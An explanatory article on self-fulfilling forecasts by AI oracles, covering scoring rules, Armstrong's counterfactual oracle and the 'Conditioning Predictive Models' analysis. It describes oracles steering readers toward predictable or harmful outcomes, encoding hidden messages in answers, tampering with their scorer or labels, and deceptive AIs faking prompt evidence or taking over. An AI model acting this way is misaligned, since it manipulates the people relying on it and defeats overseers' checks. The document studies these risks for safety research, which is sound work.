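# Self-fulfilling predictions by AI oracles and predictive models

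## How a forecast can cause its own outcome, and what scoring for accuracy rewards

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true because people act on it. Oracles are prone to making such predictions because people use their answers to decide what to do. An oracle scored for accuracy can therefore raise its score either by predicting events better or by giving answers that lead people to act in ways that make events easier to predict.

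### Why an oracle looked safe

An AI that acts by itself needs a goal, and a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do great damage. Getting the goal right has turned out to be harder than people expected. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered the narrower option of building an AI that only answers questions and leaving the acting to people. They found considerable challenges even with this approach. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes its appeal as the hope that a system that only reports its beliefs will never acquire a drive to change the world.

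Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are now pursuing a version of this proposal called Scientist AI, which pairs a model that generates theories about the world with a program that answers questions from those theories. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a prominent example of an oracle. According to the paper, one of the basic difficulties with all oracles is that their advice can change the situation it is about.

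The problem of self-fulfilling forecasts arises even for an oracle whose only aim is to do well on the accuracy score its designers chose. In a way, this makes it more awkward than the separate problem of an oracle that could slant its answers to serve hidden aims.

### Public forecasts before AI

Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) named the phenomenon and gave its best-known illustration, a parable about a bank. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank becomes insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails. He also saw that a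 good track record does not vindicate a prophet, who can "cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right" even when the prophecy caused those events.

Economists had meanwhile been arguing about whether a public forecast of human affairs could be correct. Oskar Morgenstern had denied that it could in 1928. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with a mathematical argument. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells that argument in modern notation.

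Suppose that a forecast gives a single probability p, say of a bank run, and let the reaction function f(p) be the real probability of a run once people have read the forecast and acted on it. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is correct after publication. On a graph of f, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which outcome and forecast agree. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve must be on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and on or below it at p = 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal at least once, so a correct public forecast exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

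Without the condition about jumps, a correct forecast may not exist. If drivers all avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and all crowd onto it when the chance is lower, no published number will be correct. Continuity does not guarantee a correct forecast either when the forecast has to draw on data about the economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Philosophers are still working on the self-defeating cases, and *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) concludes that they sometimes make prediction impossible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists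 but did not give a way to compute one.

For AI oracles, the more important gap is that Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine which fixed point a forecaster would pick. The theorem guarantees at least one, but there may be several, some much worse for people than others. The forecaster's choice depends on what it gains from each.

### Proper scoring rules

Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting scores best on average, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. S(p, q) is the average score for reporting p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if S(q, q) is larger whenever p differs from q.

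Two such rules come up again and again. If the forecast gives probability pᵢ to the outcome i that actually happens, then:

- the quadratic rule pays 2pᵢ minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities (it is the familiar Brier score, rescaled);
- the logarithmic rule pays log pᵢ.

The logarithmic rule is also the standard training objective of large language models with its sign reversed, so it is hardly an exotic choice.

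Under either rule, an honest forecaster scores higher on average when outcomes are more predictable. With two outcomes, an honest forecast of 50% scores an average of 0.5 under the quadratic rule, 90% scores 0.82, and certainty scores 1. This is normally harmless, because a weather forecaster would score higher in a desert than in Manchester but cannot make Manchester's weather more predictable. In performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, the forecast influences the outcome it describes, so the forecaster can partly control how predictable that outcome is.

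A little algebra separates the two parts. For a two-outcome question the average quadratic score equals

S = 1 − 2(p − f(p))² − 2f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first deduction is for error, the gap between the forecast and the real chance. The second is for uncertainty, which is largest when the real chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If f is constant, only the error term depends on the forecast, so an honest forecast scores best. If f varies with p, the uncertainty term depends on the forecast too.

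### A bank run, worked through

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, bring Merton's parable up to date. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

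The published forecast equals the real chance at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. When the forecast is 10%, for example, readers stay calm and leave their money where it is, so the real chance is 10%. If the forecast is slightly above 60%, the real chance is higher than the forecast, and if it is slightly below 60%, the real chance is lower.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the function and its fixed points. The scores below are calculated from their formula and the quadratic rule.

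| Published chance of a run | Real chance of a run | Deduction for error | Deduction for uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.005 | 0.151 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

Among the three accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well. The difference matters to depositors, because the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 10% and probably fail if it is 90%. But a predictor optimized only for accuracy has no reason to choose 10% over 90%.

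Forecasting that the run is certain earns the highest score, 0.892, even though the real chance given that forecast is 94.6%. Compared with the accurate forecast of 90%, it loses 0.006 to error but gains 0.078 from lower uncertainty, because it frightens a few more depositors and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Among low forecasts, the best is about 3%, which scores 0.844. It understates the real chance of about 8%, because calming depositors also makes the outcome easier to predict. The forecast with the highest expected score once its own effect is counted, here p = 1, is called the performatively optimal forecast.

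The logarithmic rule reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Under this rule, the best report is never 100% for an event that might not happen, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. In the same calculation, the newspaper's AI now scores best by reporting about a 97% chance that the bank will fail, which raises the real chance to about 94%.

### Two separate faults

The example contains two problems, and a cure for one of them need not touch the other.

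One effect of scoring for accuracy is a pull towards extreme outcomes. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), an earlier forum version of the work, proves this for fixed points (forecasts that are accurate once made) on two-outcome questions. For any fixed point, a strictly proper rule gives a higher score either to every fixed point above it or to every fixed point below it. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic rules do, the more confident of two fixed points always scores higher. A predictor that made only accurate forecasts would therefore still gain by choosing which of them to make true.

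A designer can influence the oracle's choice, because some strictly proper rules favour one named outcome. One such rule gives an honest forecaster an average score of (1 − p)², so at the bank's fixed points an accurate 10% scores 0.81 and an accurate 90% scores only 0.01. That would favour the solvent bank, but only because somebody knew beforehand which outcome was good and built it into the score, which amounts to giving the oracle a goal. The forecast would still be wrong, because the highest-scoring report is about 2%, while the real chance would be about 8%.

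The forum authors worry about the pull towards predictability because the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under an AI's control. They grant that a single yes-or-no forecast may not change much, but they worry about influence that accumulates over many forecasts, or over forecasts with many possible outcomes. The theorems establish the direction of the incentive. How far an oracle could follow it depends on how many people listen and how much they let it influence them.

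The other fault is inaccuracy, which the forum version explains with an analogy. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in a market for securities that pay one dollar if some event occurs. Suppose a trader has bought many securities that pay out if the bank collapses, each at a price below the trader's honest estimate, and so now has a stake in the collapse. If buying one more at too high a price would alarm depositors, the purchase may be worth the small loss because the alarm raises the value of the securities the trader already holds. The price at which the trader stops buying therefore no longer reveals what the trader believes.

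### When is the best-scoring report honest?

Scoring for accuracy can reward an oracle for misreporting even when a question has only one fixed point. For any strictly proper scoring rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function that has no other fixed point but under which a different report scores higher. This is possible even if the outcome probabilities must always move less than the forecast does.

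The proof starts from an imaginary world in which every forecast comes true exactly, and some forecast more extreme than the chosen one scores higher. It then bends the reaction function very slightly towards the chosen forecast, just enough to make that forecast the only fixed point. This changes the scores only slightly, so the more extreme forecast still scores higher, although it is now slightly inaccurate.

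Suppose the only fixed point is 60%, and moving the forecast away from it moves the real chance a quarter as far in the same direction. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast with the highest expected score is then 65%, while the real chance is 61.25%. If the real chance moves half as far as the forecast, the highest-scoring forecast is 100%, while the real chance is only 80%.

The quadratic score normally rewards moving away from an honest forecast, which is a fixed point p of the reaction function f. Near p, the score's error term is flat because a tiny error adds almost no penalty, but the uncertainty term changes the score at the rate 2f′(p)(2p − 1), where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. Honesty can be optimal only if that rate is zero, which means that either the forecast has no local influence on the outcome or p is exactly 50%.

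Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. They assume that the scoring rule is smooth and that the reaction function is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions whose values and slopes are not concentrated on any particular number. Then, with probability one, no forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both a fixed point and performatively optimal. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give an outcome zero probability, which can be both fixed points and optimal. It also doesn't give the size of the error, so an oracle that is almost never exactly honest might be wrong only in the fourth decimal place.

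The report with the highest expected score can differ from the real chance by at most the strength of the forecast's influence, multiplied by the steepness of the scoring rule and divided by its curvature. Strength of influence is the largest ratio between a change in the outcome and the change in the forecast that caused it. For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the limit is half the influence. If the real chance shifts by at most one percentage point for every ten points of forecast, the best report is off by at most five points. In simulations with straight-line reaction functions, the worst cases reached this limit for influence up to one half. The logarithmic rule did better in that range, with a worst error of roughly a fifth of the influence, or about five percentage points when the influence is a quarter.

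So an oracle's forecast will be nearly honest if hardly anybody acts on it, but the forecasts people most want are the ones they would act on.

### Can a better scoring rule repair this?

When there are only two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can in theory reward nearly accurate forecasts even if the forecast influences the outcome. Given any limit on that influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper scoring rule whose best report is as close to the real probability as the designer likes. The rule grows exponentially with the forecast probability, so its curvature is large compared with its steepness everywhere. As a result, misreporting always loses more score than the shift in the outcome gains.

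A scoring rule that keeps the error small has very uneven stakes. Suppose the outcome can move as far as the forecast does, and the designer wants an error of at most 0.01 on the paper's distance measure. By the paper's formula, the penalty for a small misreport is then about 130,000 times as large near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Nobody would pay a human expert on such a scale, and an AI trained on it might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Another theorem shows that every rule that achieves the same accuracy, not just the exponential construction, has stakes that vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

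The repair also does not remove the pull towards extremes. When there are several fixed points, the special rule still ranks them, and the best-scoring report is close to either the highest or the lowest fixed point. The newspaper's AI would then give a nearly accurate forecast of whichever outcome scored better under the rule.

With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee accuracy. For any given strength of influence, there is a level of error that no such rule can get below in all cases. A forecast over two outcomes can only move up or down a line, but a forecast over three can also move sideways, along a curve on which all honest reports earn the same score. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function in which a sideways step away from the truth directly makes the outcome more predictable. The gain from predictability outweighs the penalty for the misstatement,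 whichever proper rule the designer has chosen. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to it, so this result also concerns forecasts that matter to their readers.

To gauge typical rather than worst cases, the same researchers simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 linear reaction functions at random and dropped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 from the real probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of 0.100.

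This toy model probably overstates the problem. With a reaction function drawn this way, announcing one outcome as certain leads to a future unrelated to the one that would follow from announcing another, and most forecasts have far less influence than that. The simulated predictor also knows the reaction function perfectly and picks whichever forecast scores best. Ordinary training may or may not produce a predictor like that, and some training procedures settle on a fixed point without ranking one above another. An older idea is to score the oracle only on forecasts that nobody has read, so that it can't earn points by influencing readers.

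## Armstrong's counterfactual oracle: forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke worked out how to score an oracle only on forecasts that nobody has read. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would see the answer.

### The design, step by step

Suppose an investor wants to know what profit a company will make next year.

1. The investor asks the question, and the oracle writes down an answer, o.
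2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. The oracle can neither predict the device nor affect it.
3. If E occurs, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real profit, F, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.
4. If E does not occur, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and the investor reads the answer.

The oracle therefore earns nothing when the investor gets to use its answer. The scheme works because the oracle has to answer before the random device determines whether the investor will read the answer. If the oracle could already tell that the investor would read it, every answer would earn zero, and the reward would not favor a true answer over a harmful one. The shutdown ends the episode, so nothing the investor does after reading can earn the oracle a reward later.

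In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it does not, and S(F, o) is the score for answering o when the truth is F. With the quadratic score S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the expected reward for answering o is

P(E) × [−(o − m)² − v].

Here P(E) is the probability of erasure, and m and v are the mean and variance of the profit when erasure occurs. Nobody sees o when E occurs, so o cannot change m or v. The best answer is therefore m, the expected value of F given erasure, or E(F | E).

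The newspaper's AI in the bank example gained by frightening depositors, because that made the outcome less uncertain. Here the corresponding uncertainty is v, which the oracle can't reduce. For a yes-or-no question under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best answer is likewise the probability of the event given erasure. P(E) multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rare doesn't change the best answer, though it does slow learning for an oracle that learns from its scores.

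Causal diagrams show the same thing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the oracle as alternating between a "read mode", in which the reward is always zero, and a "reward mode", in which nobody reads the answer. Neither mode has a path from the answer through its readers to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two copies of the world, one with readers and one without, and puts the reward only in the second. A later variant, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), moves the erasures into the AI's planning, so that they happen only in a modelled world. Users then never lose an answer, but they depend on the model correctly predicting what happens when nobody reads the answer.

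### Fictional companies and a planted cheat

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits responded to published forecasts. A small neural network learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when readers saw them.

One company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The trained network forecasts 6, which is correct as long as the forecast stays hidden. Once it is public, the profit becomes 0.7 times the baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast, or 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast readers get is 1.8 too low. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be correct, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle isn't trained to find that number, because it is scored only on forecasts nobody reads.

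Armstrong later simulated the alternatives, using a forecast between −5 and 5 that affects the outcome. Two forecasts, −2 and 4, are self-fulfilling on average. Armstrong also added a narrow range around 2.5 where the forecast is perfectly accurate, to represent an answer that hacks the system or tricks a person. A predictor that tried 101 possible forecasts and kept the best one settled in that range.

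Another predictor averaged past outcomes without accounting for its own influence on them. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, by far the less accurate of the two self-fulfilling forecasts, and in the rest it stuck at the lower limit of −5. The counterfactual oracle also averaged past outcomes, but only those from the one time in ten when its forecast was erased and replaced with 0. It quickly settled on 1, the true average outcome in that case. Leaving its own influence out of the calculation did not protect the averaging predictor, because its data already contained that influence.

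### Prediction without a reward

The 2017 design gives the oracle a reward to maximise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a plain sequence predictor, a program that guesses the next item in a series, could be used instead. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could. The predictor sees a series of observations, and a special message, e, enters the record whenever an erasure occurs. The predictor always predicts the next observation as if e had just arrived. If no information leaks out, what follows e cannot depend on the prediction.

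In this version, an answer predicts what would have happened if nobody had seen it. Comparing the predictions with and without e also gives an estimate of how much publication would change the outcome.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) explains the idea in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a trainer compares a model's output with the correct answer, called a label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. A counterfactual oracle is a supervised learner that keeps learning while people use it and whose output never affects the labels. Erasure means that the random device has picked the current case for training.

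The device chooses whether an answer will be scored or read only after the model has given it. This supports Christiano's argument that if the model cannot predict the choice, it cannot distinguish training cases from the cases people will use, so good behaviour in training should carry over to use. A model trained once on old data offers no such assurance, because the world changes after the data is collected.

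*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule for Scientist AI. The training run that produces the predictor excludes the consequences of its published predictions, but a later run can use observed outcomes as data. Those outcomes could include events that earlier forecasts helped to cause. Erasure would have kept such events out of the data.

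### Restricting the oracle to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to pick its answer from a short list. People read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens next. The short list is the safeguard because it limits how much the oracle can convey.

Armstrong illustrated the danger of longer answers with a company owner who asks an oracle for next year's profit and gets the answer £192,116,518,914.20. If the owner splits the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and reads them as letters of the alphabet, they spell SUPERINT, a hint to build a superintelligence that would deliver exactly that profit. An oracle that had to choose among "loss", "small profit" and "large profit" couldn't send such a message.

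An oracle limited to a short list of answers could still fulfil its own forecasts. An owner who hears "zero profit" may conclude that the business is doomed and close it, and most short lists would include zero. In Armstrong's simulation, a predictor limited to 11 whole numbers did not find the planted cheat, but in about half the runs it settled on −2, one of the self-fulfilling forecasts.

The low-bandwidth oracle therefore suits "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would score highest if nobody read it also scores highest when people do. Asking which of ten roads will be emptiest doesn't qualify, because drivers would fill whichever road the oracle named. Asking which of several research teams will do best may qualify, if publicity helps a team less than talent does. Armstrong and O'Rorke recommended breaking larger problems into small questions and verifying each answer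 before asking the next. They also warned that two such oracles could each supply part of a dangerous message.

### Which questions can be scored?

The scorer must be able to grade a counterfactual oracle's answer without anybody having used it. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask either kind of oracle, and had to remind entrants that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer. A question about a company's profit meets this requirement, but "How can we cure Alzheimer's disease?" doesn't, because nobody has tried the proposed cure when the answer is erased. The score also has to arrive by the end of the episode, which makes questions about 2050 hard to use.

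The best reply is to ask the oracle about work that people will do themselves if the answer is erased. *Contest*, the post in which Armstrong announced the prizes, gives the example of funders choosing among a million research projects. The funders commit to picking two teams at random if they don't see the answer, paying both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival.

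Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracles with several entries of this type. One asked the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI alignment forum, with a program comparing its predictions with the posts that readers ranked highest. Armstrong wrote in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) that the best suggestions all got the oracle to describe what people would have achieved had they done the work. This saves a lot of labour, because people have to do the work only when an erasure occurs, but it limits the oracle to answers that people could have reached anyway.

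### Other oracles bring the influence back

An investor whose answer has been erased will be tempted to ask another oracle. Suppose erasures are rare and the investor in the company with a baseline profit of 6 does this. The backup oracle answers 6, the investor reads it, and the profit becomes 7.8. The main oracle is trained only on occasions when its answer was erased, and on most of those the investor read the backup's forecast, so its best answer is close to 7.8. If the investor reads that answer, the profit becomes 8.88. With enough backups, the main forecast approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that the design was supposed to avoid.

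Armstrong's remedy is a rule against giving the same problem to several oracles. One investor can follow the rule, but others in the market may not. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that if rival firms run their own oracles and one firm erases its forecast, people can still read the others, so the oracles are trained on outcomes that other oracles' forecasts have influenced. Using similar models makes this worse, because the market may already have seen a copy's forecast that matches the erased one. Erasing all the answers together would solve the problem, but every firm would have to use the same random draws.

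One entrant to *Contest* suggested that a user promise to write a message to their past self in a week if the oracle stays silent, then ask the oracle to predict that message. The entrant then realized that a hostile AI could take over during that week and write the message itself, and the oracle would faithfully pass it back. Overlapping oracles could relay such a message from decades ahead.

A partial fix that came out of the discussion is for people to stop using oracles after an erasure, for a period equal to the erased forecast's horizon, with insurance to compensate them for the lost answers. This breaks the chain, though a message could still travel back one step. The scenario requires an oracle that can predict a hostile AI's message in detail. It therefore matters for very capable oracles that give long answers, but hardly at all for forecasts of next quarter's profits.

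### Can the oracle cheat the scorer?

The derivation treats the score as a mathematical quantity, but in practice a computer has to calculate it. The AI researcher Alex Turner objected that this computer is part of the world the oracle might affect, so the designers are still running a system that looks for ways around their defences. Wei Dai replied that the defences can be simple, with the answer kept in isolated memory until the label arrives and a program then measuring the distance between the two. That gives an oracle much less to exploit than a human reader does. The forum-posts question is less secure, because judging whether two essays are similar requires another AI model, which the oracle might learn to fool.

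Wei Dai later came to think the difficulty was deeper. A model that aims to be close to the label and a model that aims for a good recorded score behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper with the record, so designers cannot tell them apart by their scores alone. Even a model that aims to be close to the label could achieve this by changing the label. The designers need a model that acts as though it had no influence over the label even when it has some, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Nobody in the discussion had a reliable method for producing one.

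### Self-fulfilling answers that never came up in training

A capable model might also infer on its own that some answers come true because people read them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes this worry precise. If forecasts never affect outcomes in the training data, several kinds of predictor fit that data equally well. The model might learn to predict the world as it will actually unfold, or as it would unfold without a prediction. It might even predict a world that contains an oracle without recognising that oracle as itself. The forecasts of these predictors differ only once people start reading them.

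Continued erasure is the best defence. Suppose the model in the company example has learned to predict the real world and so forecasts 10.5. On the next erased occasion the profit is 6, the error is 4.5, and training pushes the forecast back down. A model trained on historical records and then released gets no such correction. Even with continued erasure, a single disastrous answer might do its harm before the next erasure allows a correction. And if the model can tell when people will read its answer, its behaviour on erased occasions isn't reliable evidence of its behaviour on the others.

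The oracle might also care about later questions, and use the answers people read to make those questions easier. Commenters on Wei Dai's post thought this risk depended on the training method. Adjusting a model to reduce its error on one question at a time doesn't reward it for helping future versions of itself. Evolutionary methods, which keep the models with the best long-run record, might well select for models that do this. Some commenters thought a model could pick up long-range aims by accident even with the safer method.

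### A forecast about the wrong world

Heitzig's objection applies even if the mechanism works perfectly. Bengio and others had suggested asking an oracle only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event is if the answer has no effect on the world. But people who ask such a question intend to read the answer, so its premise is false. If the outcome depends on their beliefs, the oracle has described a different world from the one they will live in. Armstrong had conceded much of this when he announced the 2019 contest, writing that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us".

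In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run would be 70% without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 70%, and the example's reaction function then puts the real chance at 71.8%. If the chance without a forecast were 30%, publishing that number would lower it to 24.6%. The oracle gains nothing by alarming or calming anyone, but depositors still react to its forecast, so the published number is wrong in both cases.

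Some outcomes, such as the timing of an eclipse, are the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. Armstrong suspected that reading it usually makes little difference in ordinary affairs too, since a donor, for example, can't give more money than they have. On this view, it makes a large difference mainly when the outcome is already finely balanced, as in some elections, or when the forecast suggests an entirely new plan.

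Some questions become safe if they specify how people react to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target "forecast-invariant" if its probabilities, given some condition, do not depend on the forecast. For example, suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is right whatever the officials do. For a counterfactual oracle to learn both forecasts, however, officials would sometimes have to try each policy when the oracle's forecast is erased, which is easier to arrange for research grants than for epidemics.

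The objection is also weak when people want the content of an answer more than a forecast. If the oracle predicts a proof that mathematicians would have written, the proof is just as valid after they read it. The objection is weaker still for warnings, because people want to know what would happen if nobody read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that an oracle asked about future risks should produce self-defeating prophecies. An engineer who hears that a dam will fail if nobody acts can repair it and prevent the failure. The objection does hold for a depositor deciding whether to join the queue at the bank, who needs to know what will happen now that everyone else has read the forecast too.

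## Language models as predictors: the analysis in "Conditioning Predictive Models"

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle needs a special training scheme, with real erasures and an automatic scorer. Large language models already exist, and their developers first train them to predict text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could use such a model safely by carefully choosing what it predicts. One use they considered was research, where people would show the model evidence that a researcher has started a project and have it predict what the researcher will have written a year later.

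### Prompts as evidence about a world

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict each word or piece of a word in a huge body of text from what came before. Nobody knows exactly what goes on inside a model that does this well. Hubinger and colleagues list possibilities ranging from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They then work out what follows from one possibility, that the model has a picture of how the world works and predicts the text such a world would produce.

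"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares the training text to footage from a camera. The camera is the process by which events lead people to write things, websites publish the writing, and a company collects and filters it. A good predictor has to model the events as well as the camera, because something outside the shot may appear in it later.

Conditioning means giving the model observations, usually in a prompt, so that it predicts what would follow in a world where those observations were made. The model infers the circumstances most likely to have produced the observations, then predicts what comes next. If a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that has little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near family, while one that has information that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

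So the user can choose the observation but not how the model explains it. Given a news report that all AI research has stopped, the model could infer that research has stopped or that an AI planted the report. This weakness affects most of what Hubinger and colleagues go on to propose.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" also assumes that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never sacrifices accuracy on one to make later ones easier. This assumption doesn't rule out self-fulfilling predictions, because a prediction can affect its own outcome.

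### What historical data leaves open

A model trained on old text has never influenced that text, so training neither rewards nor penalises it for accounting for its own influence. Its behaviour once people read its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises to situations it did not encounter in training. The text contains examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and a model could learn to copy that reasoning.

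A model that accounts for its influence on the world has to predict a world that contains its prediction. It could avoid an endless regress by starting from a rough guess about its own answer, or by revising its prediction only a few times. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, though nobody knows what guess the model would start from. They worry more about a model that searches for a forecast that will come true once people read it.

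"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives the example of a model trained on past share prices and news. The model's owners ask for the price of a stock a year from now and trade on the answer, and the model's forecast takes their trading into account. If the model forecasts a decline, the owners sell, the price falls and the forecast is right. A forecast of a rise might have come true in the same way, so the facts about the company aren't enough to determine which answer the owners get.

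If a language model chooses among self-fulfilling predictions by expected accuracy, it will tend to favour predictable outcomes, like other oracles, but it can write pages of persuasive detail as well as give a single probability. Hubinger and colleagues also fear that this tendency could favour outcomes in which people die, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones".

People's refusal to carry out plans that are forecast to end badly gives them only limited protection against harmful self-fulfilling forecasts. It gives the model an incentive to search for predictable futures that look good to people, who are poor judges of complicated futures a long way off. A forecast that looks bad can also fulfill itself. If shareholders hear that a price will fall, they would all be better off if nobody sold, but each of them is still better off selling.

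*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by two of the same researchers, presents appearances as less of a problem. A forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it, so the model may gain nothing by making it look better. This is a fair reply to the first worry, but it doesn't solve the problem for the shareholders.

### Asking about a world where nobody reads the forecast

One remedy applies Armstrong's idea of erasure through the prompt. The user asks the model to predict a world in which people ignored its forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model has to infer why they did. One possible reason is that a deceptive AI has already taken over, in which case the model will predict what that AI would write.

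Hubinger and colleagues suggest a better version. People commit to using a random number generator to decide whether to look at the forecast, and the user states in the prompt that the result was to ignore it. The people in the predicted world are then behaving sensibly, and only the number is unusual. But the user can give the model only a report of the number, and an AI that had tampered with the generator would produce the same report.

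Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a hidden AI that would fake the result. If "ignore" honestly comes up one time in 1,000, a report of that result raises the probability of a hidden AI to about 1%. If it comes up one time in a million, the probability rises to about 91%. In Armstrong's scheme, erasures really happened, so making them rare only slowed learning. When a prompt reports the result, making it rarer makes faking a more likely explanation. Setting the chance of "ignore" at one half would keep the probability of a hidden AI at about 1 in 50,000, but the owners would have to discard half their forecasts to keep their commitment.

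The people in the prediction may also notice that something very unlikely has happened, conclude that they are living in a simulation, and act accordingly.

Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem, as they were for Armstrong's oracle. Even if no one reads the model's forecast, people may consult another AI that has worked out what that forecast would have been.

A model doesn't need any concept of itself to get caught in such a loop. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical model that forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is plausible. In the story, an important person consults a second predictor with a perfect record. It would be implausible for that predictor to be wrong, so the model changes the predictor's forecast to match events. The new forecast changes what the important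 person does, so the model must change the events too. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast and events agree. The model reaches it without trying to influence anyone.

### Asking about the past

A forecast can't change something that has already happened, so the user could limit questions to the period between the end of the training data and the building of the model. This largely avoids self-fulfilling predictions, but the period is short. The user could instead describe an alternative past, such as one in which nobody developed advanced AI, and have the model predict decades of research from there. That would be much more useful, if the model could make those predictions without relying on its data about what actually happened.

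Either way, no prompt can remove the evidence that somebody built the model, which tells it something about later events. Its size and design are further clues. The model might treat its own existence as fixed and make every history it predicts lead to a world that contains it, in which case it would be predicting itself again. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be tolerable, because the resulting forecasts may be self-fulfilling only in the imagined world. It would still be dangerous if the model found forecasts that come true in almost any world, including the real one.

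Similar models can lead to self-fulfilling predictions even in a past that doesn't contain this one. If developers in the predicted world trained another AI in much the same way, the model may reason that its own answer and the other AI's answer will match. It can then do best by choosing an answer that would become true if *both* of them gave it. This is known in the literature as acausal influence, because neither model affects the other, but the choice of one is good evidence about the choice of the other.

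### A predictor blind to its own influence

Both remedies depend on finding questions whose answers the model doesn't influence. A model that ignores its influence on every question would be better, a property that *Underspecification of Oracle AI* named consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind model could contain the information that traders read forecasts, but it would choose its own forecast as though the choice had no effect on them.

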